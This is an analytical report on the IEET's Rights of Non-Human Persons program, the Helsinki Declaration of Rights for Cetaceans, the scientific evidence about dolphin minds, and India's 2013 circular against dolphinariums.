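# The IEET's Rights of Non-Human Persons Program and the Campaign for Cetacean Personhood

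## The IEET program and its idea of a non-human person

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank, announced its Rights of Non-Human Persons program in February 2011. George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and bioethicist, led the program. Its organizers held that some animals, including great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins, are persons and should have basic legal rights like those of human beings. Scientists and philosophers had already launched a campaign for the rights of cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) with a declaration in Helsinki in May 2010. The IEET took up that campaign nine months later as one case of a more general claim about what a person is.

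The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004. According to its entry in Idealist's directory of nonprofits, *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, the institute emphasizes "human enhancement technologies", such as drugs, implants and genetic changes that would extend people's physical and mental abilities. The link between this work and a campaign about dolphins is philosophical. Anyone who expects people to rebuild their own bodies and genomes has to decide whether the resulting beings would still have human rights.

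In 2002 the bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews called for a treaty against inheritable genetic modification, partly because they saw membership in the human species as central to human rights. Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, replied that what we value in human life is the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, and that the genome is irrelevant. He took his definition from John Locke, for whom a person is a thinking being that can recognize itself as the same being at different times and places. Our enhanced descendants would meet that definition, and great apes and whales might too. Seven years before the program opened, Hughes wrote that both apes and whales had a serious claim to rough moral parity with us. He called the opposing view "human-racism". In *Beyond The Human Race* (2010) he added that the moral community had already grown from white male property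 owners to all of humanity and could expand a little further, to include gorillas and cyborgs.

In *The Difficult Questions of ‘Personhood’*, Mike Treder (2009), the institute's managing director, drew a diagram with "human" and "person" as two overlapping sets. He counted most humans as persons, but thought a few with profound brain damage might not be. He counted great apes, cetaceans and some future cyborgs as non-human persons, but excluded apes with equally severe disabilities for the same reason. He then added corporations because the law calls them persons.

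Corporations and dolphins belong in that diagram for different reasons, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the senses of "person". "Human being" is a biological term for a member of our species. A person, in the IEET's usage, is a being with certain mental capacities, such as self-awareness. A being has moral standing if we ought to weigh its welfare for its own sake, as Riddle (2014) explained in *Evolving Notions of Nonhuman Personhood*, an article in the IEET's journal. On her account, an animal that can feel but has no more sophisticated mental capacities, such as a crab or lobster, has limited moral standing but is not a person.

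A legal person, finally, is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights, and this status has little to do with having a mind. A commentary on the IEET website pointed out that American law has recognized corporations, municipalities and ships as persons while classing animals as property. The division between persons, who hold rights, and things, which people own, goes back to Roman law. A chimpanzee could therefore be a person in the IEET's sense but a thing in court, while a shipping company could be a person in court but not in the IEET's sense. Even so, the terms are easily confused. Riddle herself equates personhood with moral standing at first and separates them only later.

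### What the IEET announced

The IEET (2011) announced the program on 11 February 2011. Dvorsky, a member of the institute's board, became its director. The program was part of a wider one, Rights of the Person, which Kristi Scott managed. Hughes, the institute's executive director, presented it as an extension of the institute's defense of human rights. Scott argued that societies have gradually included groups they once excluded, and that the next such groups are non-human.

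The institute's mission statement named great apes, cetaceans, elephants and parrots as animals with the characteristics of a person, such as self-awareness, intentionality (roughly, acting with a purpose), creativity and symbolic communication. It said these animals have a right to live in liberty, without undue confinement, slavery, torture, experimentation or the threat of unnatural death. It also said they should live in their natural habitats or, where that is impossible, in the best captivity people can arrange, such as a sanctuary. Although the institute spoke of "human-level rights", its list was short, consisted mostly of things people must not do to the animals, and did not include political rights such as voting.

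The institute planned four kinds of work. It would refine the definition of a person and the criteria sufficient to recognize a non-human person. It would also support neuroscience on the processes that give rise to personhood, persuade the public, and supply evidence and arguments to like-minded groups. The plan did not include lawsuits or draft legislation. A separate American group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, brought lawsuits.

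### From capacities to rights

Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Any being with certain mental capacities is a person, whatever its species.
2. Some animals have those capacities.
3. Every person has a right to life, to liberty, and to freedom from torture and experimentation.
4. Those animals therefore have these rights, and the law ought to recognize them.

Dvorsky relied mostly on the claim about animals' capacities. Research had revealed so much about animal minds, he said at the launch, that "we really have no choice" but to take the idea seriously. But evidence about animals cannot show which capacities make a person, or that a capacity such as self-awareness confers a right to life. In *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature* (1983), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin surveyed attempts to define personhood and found no serious proponent of a strictly scientific criterion. Every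 definition she found was a proposal about whom to treat as a person, and writers tended to reach the definition that suited values they already held. Her material came mostly from debates over abortion and the end of life, but her point also applies to debates over animals.

Legal personhood has never depended on a checklist of mental capacities, as the case of the ship shows. Legislators and judges create legal persons when they see reason to. Dvorsky said that some animals "meet the criteria of legal personhood", but his argument only supports the claim that legislators and judges should grant them that status.

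The IEET named the animals in its program before it had settled its criteria for personhood. It described their traits as "consistent with" those of a person and ended its list of traits with "many others". The first item on its work plan was to determine which traits are sufficient for personhood.

Dvorsky later cited, as an example of a finished list, the bioethicist Joseph Fletcher's *Indicators of Humanhood* (1972), published in *The Hastings Center Report*. Fletcher proposed fifteen positive traits, including self-awareness, self-control, a minimum of intelligence, a sense of past and future, concern for others, and curiosity. A patient in a permanent vegetative state with no brain activity does not meet this standard, but Dvorsky thought that certain animals do. Macklin had noticed that such a high standard also excludes newborns, patients with dementia, and many people with a mental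 illness or an intellectual disability. She also noted that Fletcher saw no need for the language of rights. Anyone who uses his list to decide who is a person still needs a separate reason to think that persons have rights.

### Shook's dilemma

The main problem with the approach is that it excludes some humans, and Dvorsky let a critic argue this point. In November 2012 he interviewed Lori Marino and John Shook, who disagreed about animal personhood, for *When does an animal count as a person?* on the science and technology website io9. Marino, an Emory University neuroscientist, had studied self-recognition in dolphins and was science director of the Nonhuman Rights Project. Shook, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, favored protecting animals but opposed calling them persons.

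Shook argued that no list of criteria for personhood can meet two requirements at once. The list must admit only those "higher" species that seem sensible to include, since nobody in the debate wants every insect to be a person. It must also admit every human being, since leaving some people out is a bad result. In his view, criteria strict enough to exclude a frog would also exclude a comatose patient, and criteria that exclude a gopher would also exclude a newborn baby.

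Suppose, as a simplification, that we could score mental capacities on a single scale. A threshold for personhood that includes every human can be no higher than the score of the least capable human. Some humans, such as those in an irreversible coma, would score at or near zero, and a threshold of zero would exclude nothing.

One solution is to accept that some humans are not persons. Hughes (2006) explicitly accepted this, giving fetuses and brain-dead patients as examples, and Treder had included it in his diagram. Shook objected partly on tactical grounds. He thought telling the public that only some humans are persons, so that horses or foxes can be persons too, would cause far more controversy than protecting animals from cruelty.

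Another answer is that the capacities are enough to make a being a person, but a being can have rights without them. A dolphin would then qualify for rights through its mind, and a newborn in some other way. The IEET's wording allows this, because it promised only to look for "sufficient" criteria. But the obvious other way for a newborn to qualify is by being human, and Hughes had called basing rights on that human-racism.

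A campaign could also judge personhood by the kind of being instead of by the individual. Riddle quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that a person must be the kind of being that is in principle capable of having a sense of self and adopting life plans, however damaged those capacities are in practice. This definition includes every human and excludes frogs. It makes species relevant again, though species other than ours could qualify. It seems the most promising solution for a campaign that names whole species, as the IEET's did, but the institute did not argue for it in its mission statement, and it is hard to reconcile with Treder's diagram.

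Marino told io9 that she personally regarded every animal with a brain as a person. She thought that consciousness comes in degrees, that it is reasonable to attribute some of it to all animals with a central nervous system, and that there is no clean line between conscious and unconscious animals. On that view, counting frogs and gophers as persons is not a problem. Yet her organization was not seeking legal personhood for frogs. She said the legal definition would follow the science, and her list was great apes, elephants, cetaceans and some birds. Her view answered Shook's philosophical objection but not fully his criticism of the campaign. If consciousness is a matter of degree, people still have to decide, without an answer from science, at which degree rights begin.

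Dvorsky himself slightly overstated the science. He cited the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, which a group of scientists had signed earlier in 2012, as support for the idea that many animals are as conscious as humans. In the sentence he quoted, the signatories credited animals with the brain structures and chemistry for conscious states and with the capacity for intentional behavior, but did not compare their degree of consciousness with that of humans.

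Marino and Shook also disagreed about whether animals need legal personhood. Shook thought that protecting animals from cruelty requires compassion, not personhood. Marino answered that all animals are still property and that existing cruelty laws are based on human concerns rather than on the animals, so only a change of legal status would make a substantive difference. She expected public attitudes to follow, as she believed they had when enslaved Africans gained legal personhood. Apart from that comparison, neither offered evidence about which kind of law works better.

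A copy of the interview under Dvorsky's name, dated 17 November 2012, includes a further argument from Shook that is missing from the text now on the site. It is unclear why the two texts differ. Shook argues that persons live in a society of mutual recognition. An animal may be a devoted friend, but it cannot be a person because it cannot acknowledge someone else's equal worth and dignity. It can still have "paternalistic rights", which a state can enforce just as strenuously. Newborns cannot return recognition either, but Shook presumably allows for them by denying personhood to beings that cannot do so "even in principle". This is Taylor's appeal to kinds, used here to exclude animals. Riddle rejects the demand for reciprocity altogether, arguing that animals can have moral claims on us even if we have none on them.

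### A few species first

The IEET deliberately kept its list of animals short. Dvorsky defended this choice on the IEET website in May 2011 against an article whose title and author remain unidentified. The article's objections came from an animal-rights perspective: other sentient animals would remain property, the program would replace one hierarchy with another, and laboratories would end up doing more experiments on animals.

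Dvorsky accepted what had been said about property and hierarchy but defended the plan. He wrote that animals would have to gain rights in stages, which meant a temporary hierarchy. All animals can suffer, but he thought their capacity for it differs, and that great apes, cetaceans and elephants are more vulnerable to emotional and existential distress. Once the public accepted that an animal could be a person, the institute would press for more species. He added that traditional animal-rights strategies had "utterly and completely failed".

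The tactic had a precedent in the Great Ape Project, whose supporters had asked New Zealand's parliament to grant great apes the rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture. The philosopher Peter Singer backed that campaign in letters that Malik (2013) published as *Human Rights and Animal Rights*, although his own principle calls for equal consideration of every being with interests.

Dvorsky's answers are uneven. He said it does not follow that other animals become fair game for experiments, which is logically correct, but the worry was probably about how laboratories would behave. A laboratory barred from using chimpanzees can switch to monkeys, and the program's plan of work did not address this. He also made the sweeping claim that other strategies had failed, but even if that were true, it would not be evidence that this one works.

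The hierarchy is harder to defend. Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues against it in The Abolitionist Approach's *Do Chimpanzees, Dolphins, and Elephants Matter More?* (2013). He imagines Mary, a brilliant historian, and Joe, who has a severe mental disability. The difference between them matters in hiring a history professor but not at all in deciding whom to use as a forced organ donor. Francione argues that only sentience is relevant to the second decision, and that by this standard a chicken counts as much as an elephant. In his view, favoring animals with humanlike minds therefore reinforces speciesism, the bias toward our own species that animal advocates set out to oppose.

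Even if an elephant has more to lose than a chicken, as Dvorsky could answer, that would not make it acceptable to treat the chicken as a resource. His better defense is the tactical one, that protecting some animals first does not rule out protecting others later. But those later steps are hard to square with the theory, which includes apes and parrots because of their sophisticated minds. To include chickens on the same principle, either chickens must turn out to be cleverer than most people think or the standard must be lowered, which would bring in Shook's frogs.

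### The objection from human exceptionalism

People who believe that human beings have a unique moral status also criticized the program, from the opposite direction. Brinkmann's *Campaign Launched to Promote Animal "Personhood"*, a report for the Catholic group Women of Grace, quoted the lawyer Wesley J. Smith on the launch. Smith saw the program as an indirect way to advance transhumanism, which seeks to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. He argued that transhumanists must first persuade society that humans are nothing special, and that raising other species to our rank would do that. He did not expect transhumanism to achieve its goals, but he feared its "eugenics values" and the damage to human self-worth.

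This has some basis as an account of where the idea came from, since Hughes's case for apes developed alongside his case for enhancement, but it doesn't weaken the case for dolphins. Dvorsky called it pernicious to argue that humanity loses value when other species gain rights. He had a point, because giving dolphins a right not to live in tanks takes nothing away from children.

The criterion itself is more vulnerable. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) argued that if self-awareness makes a person, then babies are not persons, and the theory would presumably permit infanticide and the harvesting of organs. This was the reviewer's inference, since Hughes's own examples in his essays of 2004 and 2006 were fetuses and the brain-dead. But Macklin, who showed no hostility to animals, had drawn much the same consequence about newborns from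 Fletcher's list, and Dvorsky's answer about extending rights does not address this objection. Hughes said at the launch that the IEET defended human rights as fully as possible, but the IEET did not explain how a newborn came to have those rights.

### How long the program lasted

The program's visible activity covers about three years. IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013) still described Dvorsky as the program's head in January 2013. The last clear activity is a conference on personhood at Yale that December, which the IEET sponsored with the Nonhuman Rights Project and a Yale bioethics center, according to BioEdge's *Yale to host conference on non-human personhood*. There is no known announcement that the program ended.

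The program's current status is unclear. In 2026 the IEET's *Board of Directors* page still listed Dvorsky as founder and chair of the Rights of Non-Human Persons program. But the IEET's *Research Programs* page from the same year lists only work on human enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and AI, military uses of AI, and the future of work. The IEET's current description of its purpose does not mention animals.

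## The Helsinki Declaration and Lori Marino's evidence on dolphins

The campaign for cetaceans that the IEET took up in 2011 began with a two-day meeting at the University of Helsinki. On 21 May 2010, eight scholars and campaigners gave public talks on the rights of whales and dolphins. They met in private the next day and agreed on the Declaration of Rights for Cetaceans. The Helsinki Group's conference page, *Cetacean Rights*, names the Italian philosopher Paola Cavalieri as organizer, and the Declaration Project's *Declaration of Rights for Cetaceans* calls the meeting her "brainchild". Cavalieri also belonged to the Great Ape Project (Ynterian 2010, *Cetaceans’ Rights Declaration is approved*). Like that campaign, the Helsinki group demanded a few basic rights for animals with complex minds.

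The other speakers included Hal Whitehead, a biologist who studies sperm whale culture, the philosopher Thomas White, and Lori Marino, who later debated Shook on io9. Two more came from the Whale and Dolphin Conservation Society, a charity now called Whale and Dolphin Conservation. The charity backed the Declaration from the start and maintains the website where people can still sign it, though Discover's *Should Dolphins and Whales Have "Human Rights"?* seems to overstate its role by calling it the organizer. Marino's *Curriculum Vitae* lists eleven authors for the Declaration, including all eight speakers.

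Marino (2010), in *Dolfinlandia*, recalled that everyone drafting the declaration accepted a right to life, but that the group debated whether to protect habitat, since commercial ships use the whales' migration routes and kill whales almost every day. They also discussed whether whales have a claim to their cultures, as indigenous peoples do, and what to do about the Inuit, who say they rely on whales for food. The final text protects both habitat and culture, with no exception for the Inuit or anyone else.

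### The ten articles

The preamble to the Helsinki Group's *Declaration of Rights for Cetaceans* (2010) starts from the principle that all persons should be treated equally, refers to research on cetacean minds and societies, and affirms that all cetaceans are persons with a right to life, liberty and wellbeing. Like the IEET's mission statement, it does not define "person".

Article 1 gives every individual cetacean a right to life, so a whaling quota can violate it even if the population thrives. Articles 2 and 3 prohibit captivity, servitude, cruel treatment and removal from the natural environment, and grant freedom of movement and residence, a phrase from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 4 bars any state, company, group or person from owning a cetacean. Article 5 protects the animals' environment, and Article 6 protects their cultures.

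The last four articles concern enforcement. National and international law should protect these rights (Article 7), and cetaceans are entitled to an international order that makes this protection possible (Article 8). No state, company or individual should undermine the rights (Article 9), and states may pass stricter laws (Article 10).

The Declaration is stricter about captivity than the IEET, which accepted sanctuaries as a last resort. Article 2 makes no such exception, although dolphins born in tanks may not survive release. A literal reading might even rule out the seaside sanctuary that Marino has since worked to create as president of the Whale Sanctuary Project.

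The preamble's weakest claim is about existing law. The authors wrote that the development of international law "manifests an entitlement to life by cetaceans". Istituto Tethys' *Cetaceans have rights* (2010), posted a week after the meeting, has the law showing only "a growing sense of entitlement", so the authors apparently strengthened the wording later. Neither version cites a treaty, and the organizers of a symposium on the Declaration, AAAS's *Declaration of Rights for Cetaceans* (2012), complained that some countries were still pressing for a return to commercial whaling.

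The Declaration was written by scholars and campaigners, not governments, and has no legal force. Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *International Declaration of Rights for Cetaceans*, class it as a civil society declaration that has not entered international law. The charity's Chris Butler-Stroud said the next step was to argue for regional and national laws, and eventually international ones. By April 2011 the group had more than 3,200 signatures and hoped to bring the text before the United Nations.

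There is no sign that the IEET had any part in the Helsinki Declaration. Nobody spoke for the institute at Helsinki, and the institute did not mention the Declaration when it announced the program. The full text appears on the IEET launch page, but below the article, among what look like readers' comments. No known article by Dvorsky or the institute promotes it. Dvorsky and the institute supported the same cause as the Declaration and, by the time of the 2012 interview, relied on the same scientist.

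### Two dolphins and a mirror

As a student at New York University, Marino damaged the brains of rats to see how their behavior changed, and then killed them. The work gave her nightmares. *Lori Marino* (Morell, 2014) reports that she turned down a full scholarship at Princeton to avoid similar experiments on cats. She earned her doctorate at the State University of New York at Albany, where she worked with Gordon Gallup, the psychologist who had shown in 1970 that chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors.

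In Gallup's mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. A chimpanzee that looks at its reflection and then touches the mark on its own face has evidently recognized itself. Dolphins have no hands, so they cannot touch the mark this way. In the early 1990s, Marino and Diana Reiss, a psychologist, put a mirror in front of two dolphins at a California marine park. The dolphins used it in several ways, but the researchers called the results only "suggestive", according to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*.

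In 1998 they began again at the New York Aquarium with two male bottlenose dolphins, Presley and Tab, whose ages Will Dunham gave as 13 and 17. According to Down To Earth's *Who's that?*, someone called a dolphin to the side of a large pool and drew on its head, fins or belly with a non-toxic marker, or rubbed it in the same way with an inkless pen. The mirror was out of sight in a smaller connecting pool, so a dolphin had to swim there to inspect itself.

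The inkless pen was a control, since a dolphin that reacted only to being touched would behave the same way after either pen. The dolphins ignored the inkless pen before they had worn any real marks, according to Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images*. Marino told ABC News' *Are Dolphins Also Persons?* (2010) that in the marking trials, a dolphin rubbed with the inkless pen would dash to the mirror but leave at once if it found no mark. A marked dolphin stayed and twisted its body to expose the mark. The dolphins also did not greet or threaten their reflections as they would another dolphin.

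Reiss and Marino published the study in May 2001 and presented dolphins as the first non-primates to pass. Marino was struck by how differently the ability must have evolved. She told Terrazas (2001), in *Marino*, that dolphins and primates last shared a common ancestor at least 90 million years ago, and that dolphins lack the frontal lobe on which much primate intelligence seems to depend.

Gallup and other critics objected to the method. Dolphins turn and twist in front of mirrors anyway, so an observer has to judge whether a particular twist is a greeting, play or an attempt to see a mark. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, summarized these objections and designed a test that needs less judgment. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins at two German zoos. The dye was transparent on both sides, or yellow on one side and transparent on the other.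 The dolphins felt the same touch on each side, and the researchers timed how long each dolphin turned each eye to the mirror.

Three of the four spent longer at the mirror when they wore a yellow mark. The males usually swam counterclockwise, which brought their right eye to the glass, but they favored the opposite direction when the yellow mark was on their left. The fourth dolphin, Darwin, made little use of the mirror and instead turned his marked eye toward the underside of the water surface, which also reflects. At one zoo the researchers also tested whether dolphins just like looking at yellow marks, but the dolphins showed no extra interest in a marked companion. This is better evidence than the 2001 study, though it still comes from very few animals. Loth and colleagues concluded that dolphins probably distinguish between self and others.

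That falls short of Locke's definition of a person, which requires a sense of oneself over time. A dolphin that finds a mark has connected a reflection with its present body, which it could do without thinking about the past or future. Some researchers interpret success in the test as self-awareness, while others think it shows only that an animal can match what it sees with what it feels its body doing. Failure also proves little, especially for animals that rely so heavily on sound.

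Researchers have also reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, passes at least part of the test. If passing were enough for personhood, some fish might qualify, and Shook's dilemma would arise again. The test works better as one piece of evidence among several.

### Bigger brains, and what they prove

Marino's other evidence comes from dead animals. For her doctorate she compared the skulls of toothed whales and great apes, and she later scanned the brains of wild dolphins that had died after stranding. Because large animals tend to have large brains, researchers often compare species by the encephalization quotient (EQ). It is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected in a typical mammal of the same size. In the usual formula, with both masses in grams,

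EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

A person with a 1,350-gram brain and a 65-kilogram body has an encephalization quotient of about 7. A bottlenose dolphin with a 1,600-gram brain and a 200-kilogram body has a quotient of about 4, and a typical chimpanzee has one a little over 2. Marino has argued that the measure ranks dolphins too low, because blubber adds weight without requiring more brain tissue.

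Large whales have much lower quotients. A sperm whale has the heaviest brain of any animal, at around 8 kilograms, but with a 37-tonne body its quotient is about 0.6, below that of a typical mammal. The formula may be a poor guide for bodies that large. An abstract from the 2012 symposium, AAAS (2012), apparently Marino's, states that cetaceans in general have brains second only to ours in relative size, but this is true only of some dolphins.

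In *Anatomical Basis of Dolphin Intelligence*, Marino (2010) relied on the structure of dolphin brains as well as their size. A dolphin's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports problem solving and self-awareness in people, is more folded than ours, and the regions involved in emotion and social awareness in humans are extensive in dolphins. But hoofed animals also have more folded brains than primates, because a thinner cortex folds more easily, and few people consider cows more intelligent than chimpanzees. The neuroscientist Jacopo Annese called the case for dolphins "very speculative", since even in humans nobody knows how brain structure relates to function. A large, complex brain makes a rich mental life more plausible, but researchers have to look for evidence of it in behavior.

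*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, a 2007 article by Marino and colleagues, describes dolphins that could, on request, repeat their last action, avoid repeating it, or use a particular body part in a new way. In another experiment, dolphins had to judge which of two sounds was higher, and could indicate that they were unsure. This suggests some awareness of what they know, which seems closer to Locke's idea of a person than passing the mirror test does.

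Nearly all of this evidence concerns the bottlenose dolphin. By 2023 nobody had tested awareness of uncertainty in any other cetacean. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of four belugas exposed to a mirror used it to look at themselves, and one of those passed a single mark test in a series. Reiss was a co-author, and the team used the criterion from the earlier dolphin studies, so the old objection about interpreting movements applies here too. The other cetaceans the paper mentions, including orcas, are all toothed whales. The Declaration also covers baleen whales, such as blue whales and humpbacks, for which there are no comparable experiments. Whitehead's field studies of culture extend the case to sperm whales, but extending it to "all cetaceans" is still largely extrapolation.

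### White's argument

White, who taught business ethics at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, tried to connect the science with rights. He spoke with Marino and Reiss at the San Diego meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) on 21 February 2010, three months before Helsinki. According to his AAAS abstract (2010), dolphins appear to be self-conscious individuals with personalities and memories, who can suffer many kinds of harm and can reflect on and choose their actions. He concluded that they are non-human persons with moral standing as individuals, and that they differ so much from us that we may need separate standards even for what counts as harming them.

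The Kimmela Center's *Dolphin Welfare vs. Dolphin Rights at the American Cetacean Society Conference* describes how he developed this last point at a later conference. He said that a person's rights correspond to the basic needs of its species. Dolphins do not need equal pay, but they do need to live with their social group because their identity depends so much on it, so they have a right not to be captive. This approach is more informative than copying a list of human rights. But it relies heavily on the idea of a person, because rats also have needs, and only personhood turns a dolphin's needs into rights.

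The San Diego session filled the room. AAAS's *Intelligence of Dolphins* (2010) lists Jerry Schubel of the Aquarium of the Pacific as the discussant, so the panel included someone from the kind of institution that Marino and White were criticizing. Marino told ABC News that the response was "very much divided".

She and White returned to present the Declaration in Vancouver on 19 February 2012. The BBC's *Dolphins deserve same rights as humans, say scientists* made the session widely known, but it was a symposium and does not amount to an endorsement by the association. Marino also spoke about captivity. *Why whales and dolphins should qualify as 'non-human people'* (Lunau, 2012) reported her saying that orcas can live 80 to 100 years in the wild but only about 25 in captivity. This compares a maximum in the wild with something like an average in captivity. Average life expectancy in the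 wild is estimated at about 46 years for females and 31 for males, so the gap is real but much smaller.

In Scientific American's *Whales, Dolphins, and Human Rights*, the science writer Jason Goldman accepted that cetaceans might deserve special protection, but found it "ridiculous" to call them non-human people. He suggested that people could grant them "cetacean rights" instead. He also questioned White's view that persons treat others with ethical consideration, pointing out that male dolphins commonly force females to mate and that some populations practice infanticide. Goldman thought human morality was the wrong standard for judging dolphins, which poses a difficulty for a definition of a person that includes morality.

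White's side had a partial reply. In Scientific American's *Nonhuman Personhood Rights (and Wrongs)*, Eric Michael Johnson reported White's view that dolphins would not vote or sit on juries. Johnson compared their proposed status with that of early corporations, which the law treated as "artificial persons" with limited rights. On this account, Goldman's "cetacean rights" and White's rights of non-human persons could be nearly identical.

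The remaining difference is in the justification. The Declaration bases these rights on the equal treatment of persons, so anyone who drops the word "person" needs another reason for them, such as the animals' capacity to suffer. White did want equality in one important respect. He told the BBC that deliberately killing such an individual is ethically equivalent to killing a human being, a view that few people who merely favor special protection for whales would accept.

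### Should scientists keep dolphins?

Presley and Tab moved to other aquariums, where both died of infections at about 20. Science's *Are Dolphins Too Smart for Captivity?* (2011) described that age as half the normal lifespan in the wild. In 2009 Marino resolved never to study a captive dolphin again, and she urged her colleagues to do the same. Reiss refused, and Marino stopped speaking to her. They still agreed on much else, including the need to end the dolphin hunts at Taiji in Japan, and by 2014 they had partly made up.

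Most of the field sided with Reiss. Stan Kuczaj, who studied dolphins both in captivity and in the wild, agreed that they are smart but saw no evidence that they are comparable to people. He said that psychologists measure intelligence badly even in humans and do worse across species. This is a fair objection to Marino's remark in Vancouver that the complexity of cetacean brains "rivals our own". It is weaker against White's view that a person needs certain capacities but does not have to match humans.

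The two sides also disagreed about how well captive dolphins live. A 2009 report sponsored by two animal protection groups found that 5.6 to 7.4 percent of captive dolphins die each year, compared with 3.9 percent in the wild. If those rates held at every age, dolphins would live an average of about 14 to 18 years in captivity and 26 in the wild. Lou Herman, who had run a dolphin laboratory in Hawaii for more than three decades, called the evidence "very, very questionable" and cited a newer study that found no significant difference. Dorian Houser, who had worked with the US Navy's dolphins, observed that they could easily jump out of their pens in San Diego Bay but do not. They may stay because they are content, or because of training and a reliable supply of fish, and their behavior in the bay is weak evidence of how dolphins fare in concrete tanks.

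Herman also found it ironic that Marino relied on captive studies to argue against captive studies, but this is not inconsistent, since people can learn from a practice that they ought to stop it. Herman and Richard Connor, who studied wild dolphins in Australia, also worried that ending captive research would leave many questions about dolphin minds unanswered, because experimenters need to train animals, repeat trials and follow individuals for months. Connor wanted to know whether dolphins plan ahead, as jays do, or notice unfairness, as dogs do.

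Marino pointed to Denise Herzing, who had spent more than two decades among wild dolphins in the Bahamas and had shown that mothers teach their calves to fish. On the panel with White and Reiss, Marino argued that research on captive animals was by then teaching scientists little of value about cetacean minds. This account comes from Marino's own organization, which added that Reiss's examples were ten to thirty years old.

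The later mirror studies count against Marino on this point. Loth and colleagues collected their data in zoos in 2014 and 2015, and their controls resolved objections to her own experiment. Marino had hoped to repeat the mirror test in the open ocean. When other researchers showed a mirror to wild Atlantic spotted dolphins, some investigated it, but none used it to examine themselves. The researchers suggested that wild dolphins may have less attention to spare for a mirror.

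## India's 2013 circular on dolphinariums

In May 2013 the Indian government decided, under its rules for licensing zoos, not to allow dolphinariums, facilities that keep dolphins or other cetaceans for public display. One of the reasons officials gave was that scientists had suggested dolphins should be seen as "non-human persons". News outlets and campaigners around the world then wrongly reported that India had recognized dolphins as persons, and the story still circulates.

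### Six proposals and a campaign

India's only known dolphin show was at Dolphin City, a park in Chennai that imported four bottlenose dolphins from Bulgaria in the late 1990s. All four died within six months, and the Central Zoo Authority, the national body that licenses zoos, then refused the park the recognition it needed to stay open. This history comes from *Recommendations Against Dolphinaria in India* (2013), a dossier that the Federation of Indian Animal Protection Organisations (FIAPO) prepared for officials. FIAPO also listed six newer proposals for marine parks and aquariums: two in Kerala, three in Maharashtra and one near Delhi.

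The largest was a marine park at Sindhudurg, on the Maharashtra coast, with a dolphin stadium and a budget of about 5.1 billion rupees (roughly $100 million). In the Kerala port of Kochi, the Greater Cochin Development Authority was considering a park with three dolphin shows a day. The company proposing it offered to supply wild-caught, captive-bred or rented dolphins.

The national environment ministry already opposed such parks in December 2011, when it asked Maharashtra not to pursue the Sindhudurg plan, according to press reports that FIAPO attached to its dossier. Officials pointed out that the law forbids capturing wild animals, and that dolphins in earlier projects had died because the operators could not look after them. The Zoo Authority objected that a park built for performances would not serve conservation, which the rules for zoos require. Maharashtra's tourism minister, Chhagan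 Bhujbal, said he was "fed up" with opposition to every project, and the state asked an institute in Pune to answer the ministry's concerns.

FIAPO campaigned with Indian and foreign groups, including the Earth Island Institute and the Born Free Foundation. Chris Draper, a researcher at Born Free, put FIAPO in touch with Marino, and her Kimmela Center supplied studies of stress-related disease and abnormal behavior in captive cetaceans. The center also disputed the claim that dolphin shows educate the public. In 2010 Marino had co-written a critique of an American zoo industry study on that question.

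The evidence in FIAPO's dossier varies in quality. For orcas, FIAPO reported annual death rates of 6.2 to 7 percent in captivity and 2.3 percent in the wild. For bottlenose dolphins, the species that parks most often keep, it conceded that some studies had found no difference. It also equated a bottlenose dolphin's understanding with a two-year-old child's, because children start to recognize themselves in mirrors at about that age. This does not follow, because two animals that recognize themselves in mirrors can still differ in almost every other mental ability.

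Around the beginning of 2013, the Animal Welfare Board of India, a statutory advisory body, told state governments and wildlife wardens to oppose any attempt to capture, transport or keep cetaceans. The board considered that dolphin shows would violate the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act of 1960. According to the Kimmela Center's *India’s Animal Welfare Board Advises ‘No’ on Dolphinariums*, the advice was not binding, and supporters of dolphin parks were contesting it.

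That spring, opponents of the Kochi park protested for weeks, according to Coelho's *Dolphin protection* (2013), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. On 8 May the environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, told the Hindustan Times, "We will not allow dolphinariums." Animal People's *India bans dolphin exhibitions* (2013) reproduces the newspaper's explanation that the cruelty and wildlife laws prohibit displaying animals for amusement. The explanation had nothing to do with personhood. The update in Humane Society International's *Victory for Dolphins* (2013) was only "cautiously optimistic" because the group wanted legislation. Nine days later the ministry acted, but through an administrative circular rather than legislation.

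### What the circular says, clause by clause

On 17 May 2013, B. S. Bonal, member secretary of the Central Zoo Authority, sent the Authority's two-page *Policy on establishment of dolphinarium* to senior officials in every state. It begins with a complaint that state governments, and tourism corporations in particular, kept planning commercial dolphinariums. Seven recitals follow, which are "whereas" clauses that give reasons for an official decision but do not order anything.

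The first three recitals set out the legal basis. The Wild Life (Protection) Act of 1972 defines a zoo as an establishment that keeps captive animals for exhibition to the public, so a dolphinarium is a zoo. Nobody may set up a zoo without the Authority's prior approval or run one without its recognition, and a Supreme Court order from November 2000 also requires that court's approval. The Authority may recognize a zoo only if it is satisfied that doing so helps protect and conserve wildlife. The fourth and fifth recitals state that the Act's schedules of protected species cover all cetaceans and that the government has made the Ganges river dolphin the national aquatic animal.

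The sixth recital is the one that became famous. The Authority states as fact that cetaceans are "highly intelligent and sensitive", then reports that "various scientists" have suggested that this intelligence means dolphins "should be seen as 'non-human persons'" with "their own specific rights". The sentence ends by calling it morally unacceptable to keep them captive for entertainment, but its grammar leaves unclear whether this is the scientists' judgment or the Authority's. The Authority does not name the scientists, explain what a non-human person is or list any rights.

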